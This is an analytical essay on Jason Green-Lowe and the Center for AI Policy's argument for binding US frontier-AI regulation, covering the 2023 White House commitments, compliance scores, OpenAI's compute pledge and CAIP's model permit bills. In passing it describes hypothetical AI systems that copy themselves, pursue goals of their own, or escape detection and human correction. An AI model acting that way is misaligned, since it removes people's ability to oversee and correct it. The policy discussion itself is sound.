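# Jason Green-Lowe's case for binding US rules on frontier AI

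## The 2023 White House commitments and the Center for AI Policy

Jason Green-Lowe is a lawyer who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group. CAIP pressed Congress for binding rules on artificial intelligence from June 2023 until its funding ran out in mid-2025. Green-Lowe argued that promises could not restrain AI companies in a commercial race, because at least one company would probably break its word, and that the government therefore needed legal power to block the deployment of a dangerous system. His proposals applied only to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

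The best-known promises of this kind date from 21 July 2023, when the Biden White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on the safety of their AI models.

### What the companies promised

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, the companies undertook to:

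1. test new models by "red-teaming", in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm. The testers would look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at hacking, at a model's capacity to copy itself, and at social harms such as bias;
2. share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards;
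3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model, against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of showing that sound or images came from AI;
6. publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, and on its proper and improper uses;
7. give priority to research on social risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
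8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

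The first seven companies had promised less than the list suggests. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed. A company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having promised to red-team it or report on it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that for the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model the company itself had produced. Without that change, a firm well behind OpenAI would have promised very little about its own models.

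The commitments include no auditor, deadline or penalty. They call for independent experts in red-teaming, but the company chooses those experts, and nobody outside the company has to check that the tests took place. The companies took on the commitments "immediately", yet no item has a completion date. For example, the duty to watermark content covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark, so a company that is slow to develop one can release unmarked systems in the meantime without breaching the commitment. The public reports have to describe tests for dangerous capabilities only to the extent that disclosure is "responsible", and in practice the company decides what is responsible.

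The Associated Press story that Fortune ran as *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow...* (2023) observed that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Two years later, Wang and colleagues tried to grade the signatories and found that the wording offered no test for whether a company had done what it promised. They had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own, on which the companies' average score was 53 percent.

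The Biden White House described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Green-Lowe and the administration thus both wanted to move toward binding rules, but the next step was legislation, which the administration could not enact without Congress.

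There were also good arguments for starting with promises. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments* (2023), welcomed the commitments because AI was moving fast and governments and companies can write and revise such "soft law" much faster than statutes. Lawyers at the firm Davis Wright Tremaine made a more modest argument in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They expected binding requirements to take time and thought the commitments provided some accountability until then. Both arguments support promises as a stopgap, but how long a stopgap can serve depends on whether the companies keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive.

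### Promises, company policies, standards and statutes

"Commitment" is used broadly in AI policy, so it helps to separate four kinds of rule by who writes them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

A promise, such as the White House commitments, is one a company makes to somebody outside it. A company that breaks its promise may damage its reputation, and perhaps lose staff or customers, but it pays no fine. A published safety policy is a company's description of its own practice. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* document, for instance, explains how the company tests its Titan text model for risks and when it brings in outside specialists. Amazon can rewrite that document itself. A voluntary government standard has some authority because it comes from a public body, but companies remain free to ignore it. The usual American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National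 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, and which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) describes as voluntary. Only a statute binds a company whether or not it agrees. The obvious example is the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft in the summer of 2023.

Executive orders fall between the last two. President Biden signed one on AI on 30 October 2023, and Wang and colleagues class it with the AI Act as a source of mandatory requirements. But a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, as Biden's successor did. The voluntary commitments outlasted the order because nobody withdrew them.

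Green-Lowe argued that promises, company policies and voluntary standards all failed because a company could decline to sign or could withdraw later. In a May 2025 essay, he made this objection to both NIST's standards and the "responsible scaling policies" in which some developers set out the precautions they will take as their models grow more capable.

Green-Lowe was open to the companies taking part in the process. In August 2024, after Amazon's general counsel called on companies and governments to align on responsible AI policies, CAIP replied with *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024). It welcomed the help of Amazon's experts in designing safety standards, but would not accept Amazon or any other company as "the sole judge in its own case" in deciding whether it had met them. CAIP wanted that decision backed by outside evaluators, requirements in legislation,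 and financial consequences for companies that fell short.

### What the law required in 2023

In 2023 no federal law required a company to test a frontier model or get permission before releasing it. Congress had passed AI laws for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service's overview *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes laws that organized federal research or governed how agencies managed AI in their own work. Members introduced at least 75 AI bills in the Congress of 2021 and 2022, and six became law. By June 2023 they had introduced at least 40 more in the new Congress, but none had been enacted.

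General law still applied. A company whose AI system discriminated unlawfully could face action under existing rules, and in September 2023 the White House spoke of using such powers. But such rules mostly apply after a product has done harm, and they gave no official the authority to block a model's release. Biden's executive order did not change this. In May 2024, with the order still in force, the Center for AI Policy wrote in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) that nobody in the US government could tell a technology company not to release a new AI because it was not safe enough. The Department of Homeland Security had just set up an AI safety board, but the board could only advise. A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still found no federal legislation establishing broad regulatory authority over the development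 or use of AI.

Proposals to change this were already circulating when CAIP began its work. Lenhart (2023), in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, a running survey of bills, noted that hearings that year had revived the idea of an "FDA for AI", an agency that could license or approve AI products in advance, as the FDA approves new medicines. One bill, from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, included a licensing office, but its licenses were for "dominant platforms" and depended on the company's standing rather than a model's capability.

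The proposal closest to what CAIP wanted came from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On 8 September 2023 they announced a one-page framework, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators also wanted companies to be liable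 in court for harms their models caused, including in suits by private citizens.

The framework went well beyond the July commitments, which included no oversight body or licensing requirement. The license depended on whether the developer maintained certain programs, but the framework did not specify what the oversight body should do when a particular model did badly in its tests. This was the most important gap for Green-Lowe, who wanted an official to have the power to refuse deployment of such a model. The framework also did not settle how licensing would work for open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to copy, a complication that JD Supra's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI* raised.

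Blumenthal called the framework the first tough, comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections and hoped for a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that the two senators had never published a bill to flesh out their one-page framework. He considered CAIP's model bills, the first of which appeared in April 2024, an attempt to supply the missing text.

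### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Its founder, Thomas Larsen, had done technical research on AI safety. When CAIP introduced itself publicly that August, it said it aimed to build a "stop button for AI" within the US government. It wanted a federal authority that would track advanced computer hardware, license the most advanced AI systems, and have the power to shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. It also wanted strict liability for extreme harms, so that developers would have to pay for them even if no one could prove carelessness. The group thought governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years to avoid a catastrophe, and it planned to tell policymakers openly that the risk it had in mind was human extinction.

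While other groups studied AI policy, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) meant to write legislative text and lobby for it. It therefore organized as a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for "social welfare" groups, which may campaign for particular laws and candidates. The more common charitable form, 501(c)(3), limits lobbying and prohibits support for candidates. Donations to CAIP were not tax-deductible, as its donation page warned. Individual donors provided most of its funding, and it refused money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware.

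The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) targeted Congress. In his 2025 essay, Green-Lowe explained that he believed only Congress was both strong enough to override the wishes of multibillion-dollar corporations and steady enough for a victory to last until the critical years. The next president can cancel an executive order, as Biden's successor did, and higher authorities can overrule a state legislature or a court, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws. The plan's weakness is that Congress rarely passes laws either, and Green-Lowe acknowledged that its schedule was slow, erratic and outside CAIP's control.

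The group emphasized three dangers. The first was bioweapons. Green-Lowe gave the example of a terrorist who uses AI to design a dangerous protein and then orders the genetic material by mail from a commercial laboratory. The second was an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems so quickly that people can no longer follow or correct what is happening. The third was gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more work and decisions to machines until they no longer control the outcome, without any single moment of disaster.

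The July 2023 commitments match this list only in part. Their red-teaming section lists biological risks first and also includes self-replication, which has at least some connection with runaway AI. The commitments don't cover gradual disempowerment, which would be hard to detect by testing one model before release anyway, because the danger comes from how a whole economy uses many models over years. CAIP's proposed remedies, a license or an audit for each frontier system, have much the same limitation.

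### Green-Lowe's background

Green-Lowe practiced law before moving into AI policy. After graduating from Harvard Law School in 2010, he worked for small firms that represented plaintiffs in injury, dismissal and eviction cases. His official biography at the Center for AI Policy lists his two main lines of work as product safety litigation and compliance counseling for nonprofits. He also had some experience in data science, building models to predict things like housing prices, and had coded neural networks himself, which he thought was enough to explain them to policymakers.

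Green-Lowe said that litigation taught him how many loopholes lie between a law and a just result, and that conduct does not stop merely because it is illegal. A lawyer who has seen companies evade binding rules is unlikely to expect much from voluntary ones. But he also did compliance work, helping homeless shelters cope with the federal regulations attached to their funding, which he said gave him "a visceral sense of why red tape is harmful". He said he drew on both experiences when he drafted legislation, closing loopholes for the sake of future litigators while trying to keep the burden on inventors and entrepreneurs small. These aims can conflict, because an exemption that spares a small firm some paperwork can also let a large one avoid the rules.

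Green-Lowe was CAIP's legislative director by August 2023, with Larsen as chief executive. The group made its first few professional hires that winter, and soon afterwards much of the volunteer team left for other projects. Green-Lowe had become executive director by 18 April 2024, when the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024) gave him that title. He had not held a formal leadership post before. He kept his old duties, so he ran the organization while also writing and editing its model legislation.

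## Why Green-Lowe thought company promises would fail

Green-Lowe made his fullest case against voluntary measures in his May 2025 essay, where he explained to potential donors why CAIP pursued binding rules even though bills to fund voluntary standards were more likely to pass. He wrote that AI companies face enormous pressure to release exciting products quickly, because a release improves their financial projections and takes customers and attention from competitors. He argued that one or two cautious companies cannot change this, since "nobody wants to be left behind".

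Green-Lowe thought it extremely unlikely that every major developer would agree to firm voluntary standards, and a single holdout could release a recklessly unsafe system. Even if they all agreed, he thought at least one would probably break its promise. That company might convince itself that the situation had changed, or want a very powerful or lucrative system more than the good publicity from keeping its promise. It would also suffer little for breaking the promise. Green-Lowe could find nothing except mandatory federal law that would offset these incentives.

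The Center for AI Policy made parts of this argument in 2024. In May, it complained that no official could stop a release ("Nobody else has a veto") and predicted that the big technology companies would talk about social responsibility but would not keep unsafe products off the market unless the law made them. In its August reply to Amazon, it attributed this to ordinary corporate incentives. It did not think Amazon unusually risky, but it said shareholders generally reward executives for raising dividends, not for keeping informal commitments.

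Green-Lowe was harsher on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written about the control of AI in the Washington Post. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, Green-Lowe agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls but called the safety part of OpenAI's agenda "vaporware", a term for software that a company announces but never releases. He said Altman wanted investments that would help his business and offered only vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future.

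There is decent evidence for the commercial pressure. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the commitments, recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a newsletter essay of February 2025, describes the pressure as a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies are better off if they all maintain strong safety practices, but each can gain market share by cutting corners while the others don't.

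Green-Lowe rejected that description for the race between the United States and China. He saw no lasting gain from recklessness, because everyone loses if either country builds a misaligned superintelligence (a system far smarter than people that pursues goals of its own). The same reasoning ought to apply to two companies in San Francisco. His claims about companies and countries are consistent only if companies are more likely than governments to misjudge the danger, or if most broken promises lead to lesser harms that fall on people outside the companies.

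### How much depends on one holdout

Green-Lowe did not estimate how likely companies were to break their promises, but a hypothetical example helps show why he worried that they would. Suppose each company independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word. The chance that all seven original White House signatories keep theirs is then 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. For all sixteen eventual signatories, it is about 19 percent. To have a 90 percent chance that all sixteen comply, each company would need to be more than 99 percent reliable.

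The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If either all the companies complied or none did, the chance of full compliance would stay at 0.9 however many signed. Real companies watch one another, and a breach by one makes the next more likely. The calculation also treats every signatory as equally dangerous, although a lapse by Adobe or Salesforce would matter much less than one by OpenAI. It leaves out developers that never signed, such as Elon Musk's xAI.

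A single breach makes company promises a failure only if it can cause irreversible harm. Most people would call it a success if fifteen out of sixteen companies watermarked their images, but it would be a disaster if even one released a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen. Green-Lowe's argument is therefore strong for catastrophic risks but fairly weak for the rest of what the companies promised in 2023.

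A statute would bind American companies that never signed anything. Among those that did sign, it would improve compliance only if enforcement raised each company's chance of complying above 0.9. If that chance were 0.99, the chance that all sixteen comply would rise to 0.85, but a law with small fines and an understaffed office might not raise it at all. A power to refuse deployment is stronger than a fine because a company cannot release the model first and pay afterwards, but it works only if officials can recognize a dangerous model.

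American law would also leave some foreign companies free to hold out. Green-Lowe supported binding international agreements and thought they would be easier to negotiate once the United States had shown that it took safety seriously. He also expected the security requirements in his proposals to slow the flow of American technology to China.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

As an example of a broken promise, Green-Lowe said that OpenAI had reneged on devoting 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI made that promise on its own on 5 July 2023, separately from the White House commitments, and it was narrower than his summary suggests. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years, to the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. This was a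 fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips.

Even so, the Superalignment team, which was at the center of this work, seems to have received far less. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

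OpenAI's defense was that the pledge covered more than one team. In the summer of 2024, five senators asked the company, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the real percentage was. NDTV reported that on 1 August Altman repeated the commitment and described it as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". He had a point, because OpenAI had said in its original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Counting all of that existing work toward the 20 percent would make the promise much easier to keep.

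It is therefore fair to say that the company "reneged" on its promise to the team, but the case against the company as a whole is unproven. The four years run until July 2027, and one of Kahn's sources said there had never been a clear way of counting. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or almost nothing until the fourth. This uncertainty supports Green-Lowe's broader argument, because it is hard to hold a company to a promise that nobody can measure.

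Google is a clearer example of a company deciding that circumstances have changed. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military project, it promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025, Wildeford notes, it dropped the promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. He allows that the change may have been justified, in which case flexibility was an advantage. But a company under commercial pressure can usually find a respectable reason like this to drop a promise.

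Green-Lowe's claim that companies lose little by breaking their promises also holds up reasonably well. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left by August 2024. Investors were less troubled. In *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the television reporter Frances Wang (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion in May 2026. A better safety record might have raised that value further, but the loss would be too small to deter a company from breaking its promises.

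Breaking a promise also hurts a company's reputation only if people find out. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their shares in OpenAI. The company's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former staff who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

### Banks, drug companies and oil companies

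In May 2024 the Center for AI Policy gave three examples of the dangers of self-regulation. It said that Wall Street's pursuit of profit had led to the 2008 financial crisis, that drug companies' influence over approvals had fueled the opioid epidemic, and that oil companies' rejection of climate research had delayed action on global warming.

Banks and drug companies are imperfect examples of self-regulation because both already had government regulators. American banks had federal supervisors before 2008, and a company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new prescription opioid. CAIP's phrase about influence over drug approval describes regulatory capture, in which an industry wins over the officials who are supposed to control it. The 2008 crisis partly supports CAIP's point, since banks traded many derivatives with little oversight. But the credit rating agencies, whose fees came from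 the issuers of the securities they rated, gave top grades to mortgage products that later collapsed. Their failure is an awkward precedent for private audits, the remedy CAIP adopted in 2025.

The oil companies are a better comparison, but their history is mostly of an industry holding off legislation, which is the problem CAIP faced in Congress.

Binding rules need protection from the companies they bind, but the risk of regulatory capture is not a reason to go back to promises. Companies that can sway a regulator with legal powers are unlikely to be stricter when they judge themselves. Green-Lowe seems to have understood the need for protection, and listed changes to keep safety officials financially independent among the kinds of edits that congressional offices accepted from CAIP.

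### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on the 2023 commitments. They assessed each of the sixteen signatories on 30 questions, making 480 judgments in all. They counted only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the full team settled the rest.

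OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. These six companies made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. No other company scored above the average of 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none earned full marks. Only Anthropic published evidence of a program to detect insider threats. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, but that cannot explain all the zeros, because for each of the three questions on this commitment, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. A few signatories develop hardly any models of their own,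 so they have little to protect.

The highest average, 92 percent, was for watermarking, but it overstates what the companies did. Half of them did not make models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave them the points anyway because they had nothing to watermark. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on testing for every risk named in the commitments or on sharing non-public information with the government.

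The scores measure disclosure, so a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score. Apart from the commitment to publish reports, the companies had not promised to make their compliance public, so a zero may mean only that a company disclosed nothing. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53 percent is not the chance that a company keeps its word. OpenAI, the top scorer, was also Green-Lowe's example of a company that broke its promises, and the 20 percent pledge did not count toward its score.

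Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, thought most of them technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. He told Transformer that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to find flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Green-Lowe expected companies to break their promises under pressure, but these commitments were worded so loosely that companies often did not need to break them.

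None of this shows that a law would have done better. Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence so far on how voluntary and mandatory approaches to AI compare.

### The case for voluntary measures

Castro and Omaar's main argument for the 2023 commitments was speed, and the record supports them on that point. By May 2024, companies had made a further round of promises, to write policies specifying which risks would trigger which precautions, while Congress had yet to pass a binding safety rule. The Center for Data Innovation also wanted the administration to keep refining the commitments and to steer Europe away from "heavy-handed regulations" such as the AI Act.

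Castro returned to the subject in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Castro replied that such numbers have no empirical basis. He argued that to cause extinction, an AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and then overcome every remaining barrier. He supported investment in security, testing, monitoring and accountability, and thought more capable AI would also give safety researchers better tools.

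Castro was arguing against pauses and bans, and Green-Lowe was not asking for either in 2025. But if Castro is right, one careless company is much less dangerous than Green-Lowe thought, and the case for a government veto is weaker. I think this argument works better against the fear of runaway AI than against the fear of bioweapons, where the danger requires only a capable model and a malicious user.

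Wildeford defends promises as a step toward law. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations before federal regulators required them, and legislators can learn from a trial period which requirements are workable. He warns that rules written too early can backfire, citing American environmental reviews, which have delayed clean energy projects for years. He also points out that promises can acquire legal force without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do, so a precaution that most developers adopt voluntarily can become the standard for judging the rest.

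State legislation offers some support for this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, finds that modest measures mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones stalled. Promises did become law in the states, but the companies' existing practice also seems to have limited how much those laws could require.

Negligence suits come only after the harm. Wildeford himself doubts that the aviation route is fast enough for AI. Airlines had decades to develop their standards and could learn from crashes, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good place to start and that stronger measures will soon be necessary, so he disagrees with Green-Lowe mostly about timing.

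### The voluntary review order and OpenAI's call for binding rules

The federal government chose another voluntary measure in 2026. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

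Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. The tests do not include biological weapons or loss of control. The order gives officials no power to hold back a model that worries them, and it expressly rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory license or permit.

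A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation, though voluntary, could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Refusing would then have consequences, which Green-Lowe thought voluntary schemes lacked, but only as long as an administration wants to apply the pressure. Two days after the signing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued for a national law with independent audits and penalties in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

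OpenAI had by then moved toward Green-Lowe's view of promises. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, called for annual independent audits and for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests models by agreement with developers, would run the evaluations. In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and he urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

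OpenAI's request for mandatory rules is very different from the op-ed that Green-Lowe had called vaporware, though OpenAI has its own interests in such rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that a well-resourced frontier company already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Lehane responds that the requirements should apply only to the few labs building the most capable systems.

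OpenAI still rejected giving CAISI the power that Green-Lowe considered essential. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments", and if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not adequately safeguard, which leaves the company to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

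## The model bills: government permits in 2024, private audits in 2025

OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would let a federal agency advise on a dangerous model but not stop it. CAIP had already drafted two model bills that would let an agency stop one. A model bill is a complete legislative text that an outside group offers to members of Congress. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) relied on government permits. The Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA) kept a permit as the last step but left most of the examination to private auditors.

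CAIP posted RAAIA in March 2024. An accompanying note, Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), linked the bill to an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI. CAIP announced the bill to the press on 9 April in Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024). Soon afterwards, Zvi Mowshowitz went through it clause by clause on his AI newsletter, in *RTFB* (short for "read the bill").

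### What RAAIA required

RAAIA sorted AI systems into four levels of concern, starting with the amount of computation in a system's final training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Below 10²⁴ FLOP, a system was of low concern and its developer had no duties. At or above that threshold, it was of medium concern, and its developer had to register a training plan in advance, test the system every month, and stop training and notify the government if the system scored 80 percent on any of several benchmarks.

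A system was of high concern if it had a capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it was at or very near the frontier of AI development. The bill gave a new agency 12 months to define the top level, "extremely high-concern". Among other things, the agency would consider whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was safely aligned. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody can provide such a proof today, so the top level amounted to a ban.

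RAAIA's 10²⁴ threshold was low. It covered models trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute, though it required only registration and testing at that level. Harithas (2025) puts GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at about 10²⁵. According to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, the European Union also set its threshold at 10²⁵, while Biden's executive order and California's 2024 safety bill used 10²⁶. Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's approach but thought the threshold should be higher.

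High-concern systems would need four separate permits to assemble the hardware, train the system, possess its weights, and deploy it. Each permit would cover one cluster, system or set of users, and a substantial change would require a new application. The president would appoint the head of the new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, subject to Senate confirmation. Its senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier company in the previous three years.

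Panels of three officials, whom the bill called "AI Judges", would score each application with help from private technical evaluators. The agency would pick the panels at random and aim for a decision within 60 days. For a deployment permit, the panel would consider evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", the developer's plan for shutting it down, and the danger that it could spread by itself or help someone build a bioweapon. A company that lost could go to an appeals board and then to court.

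The agency would also track high-performance AI chips. Developers would be strictly liable for harm, with an exception for good-faith errors, and could not avoid liability by arguing that a system's misalignment was unforeseeable. Training a system after being refused a permit, or lying on an application, would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. In an AI emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier development for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend the emergency.

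### Chilson's criticisms and Green-Lowe's letter

The best-known attack on the bill came from Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute. He is also a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, according to his author page at Reason. Chilson called the bill "shocking in its authoritarianism" in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Green-Lowe (2024) called the article "deeply misleading" in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* and disputed three of its claims.

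Chilson wrote that the agency would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. According to Mowshowitz, the clause on weather forecasting provides a fast-track form of less than two pages, which developers of self-driving cars, search engines and fraud detectors could also use. That is a very light burden, but it isn't an exemption. Chilson's claim was more misleading than Green-Lowe's, since developers of small weather models would have no obligations to the agency.

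Chilson made the stronger argument about open-source software. He said that projects would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe answered that open-source developers would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, which doesn't address tracking. Under RAAIA, regulators scoring an application for a permit to hold weights would consider whether the applicant knew its customers' identities, and regulators scoring an application for deployment would consider its plan for traceability. Someone who publishes weights for anyone to download can provide neither. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model would fail five of the eight deployment considerations outright. He concluded that the bill's logic made open high-concern models illegal, despite its language about weighing their benefits, and he approved. Chilson's claim was still too broad, because the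 permit rules applied only to high-concern systems and most open-source projects are far below that level.

They also disagreed about the emergency powers. Chilson said the administrator could shut down the frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe said the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Both could be right if a shutdown could last up to six months but needed the president's approval to continue past two. Even on Green-Lowe's account, one appointed official could shut down the industry for two months without the president's approval.

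Green-Lowe's short letter did not answer several of Chilson's other points. Chilson wrote that the bill would make it a crime to buy or even transport a single covered chip without the right form. He also argued that the agency would be funded by the fees and fines it collected, which would give it a reason to collect more. He objected, too, to a "one-way ratchet" that made it easy for the agency to tighten rules and hard to loosen them.

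Mowshowitz had skipped the rulemaking section on his first reading and went back to it because Chilson had said it exempted the agency from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress strike down new regulations. This was an exaggeration. The agency could skip the usual waiting period before a rule took effect, but Congress could still disapprove the rule afterwards.

Once Congress has rejected a rule, an agency may not reissue one that is "substantially the same". A neighboring clause in RAAIA, which was harder to defend, treated a rule as different if at least one important threshold or consequence had changed by 20 percent. If Congress struck down a rule with a $1 million penalty, the agency could bring it back with a $1.2 million penalty. Mowshowitz called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed.

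### The constitutional objection

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called RAAIA an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it takes place, and American courts presume such bans unconstitutional. Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark, complained that libertarian critics say this about every bill, but he did not answer the legal point.

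The objection can succeed only if a court accepts that releasing a model is a form of speech. The most helpful precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was expression and that the government could not require a license to export it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges settled the question. Model weights are also harder to defend as speech than source code, because no programmer writes them and hardly anyone can read them. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, but the law on them is also unsettled, and in October 2025 Reason itself described free speech protections for AI companies as "legally ambiguous".

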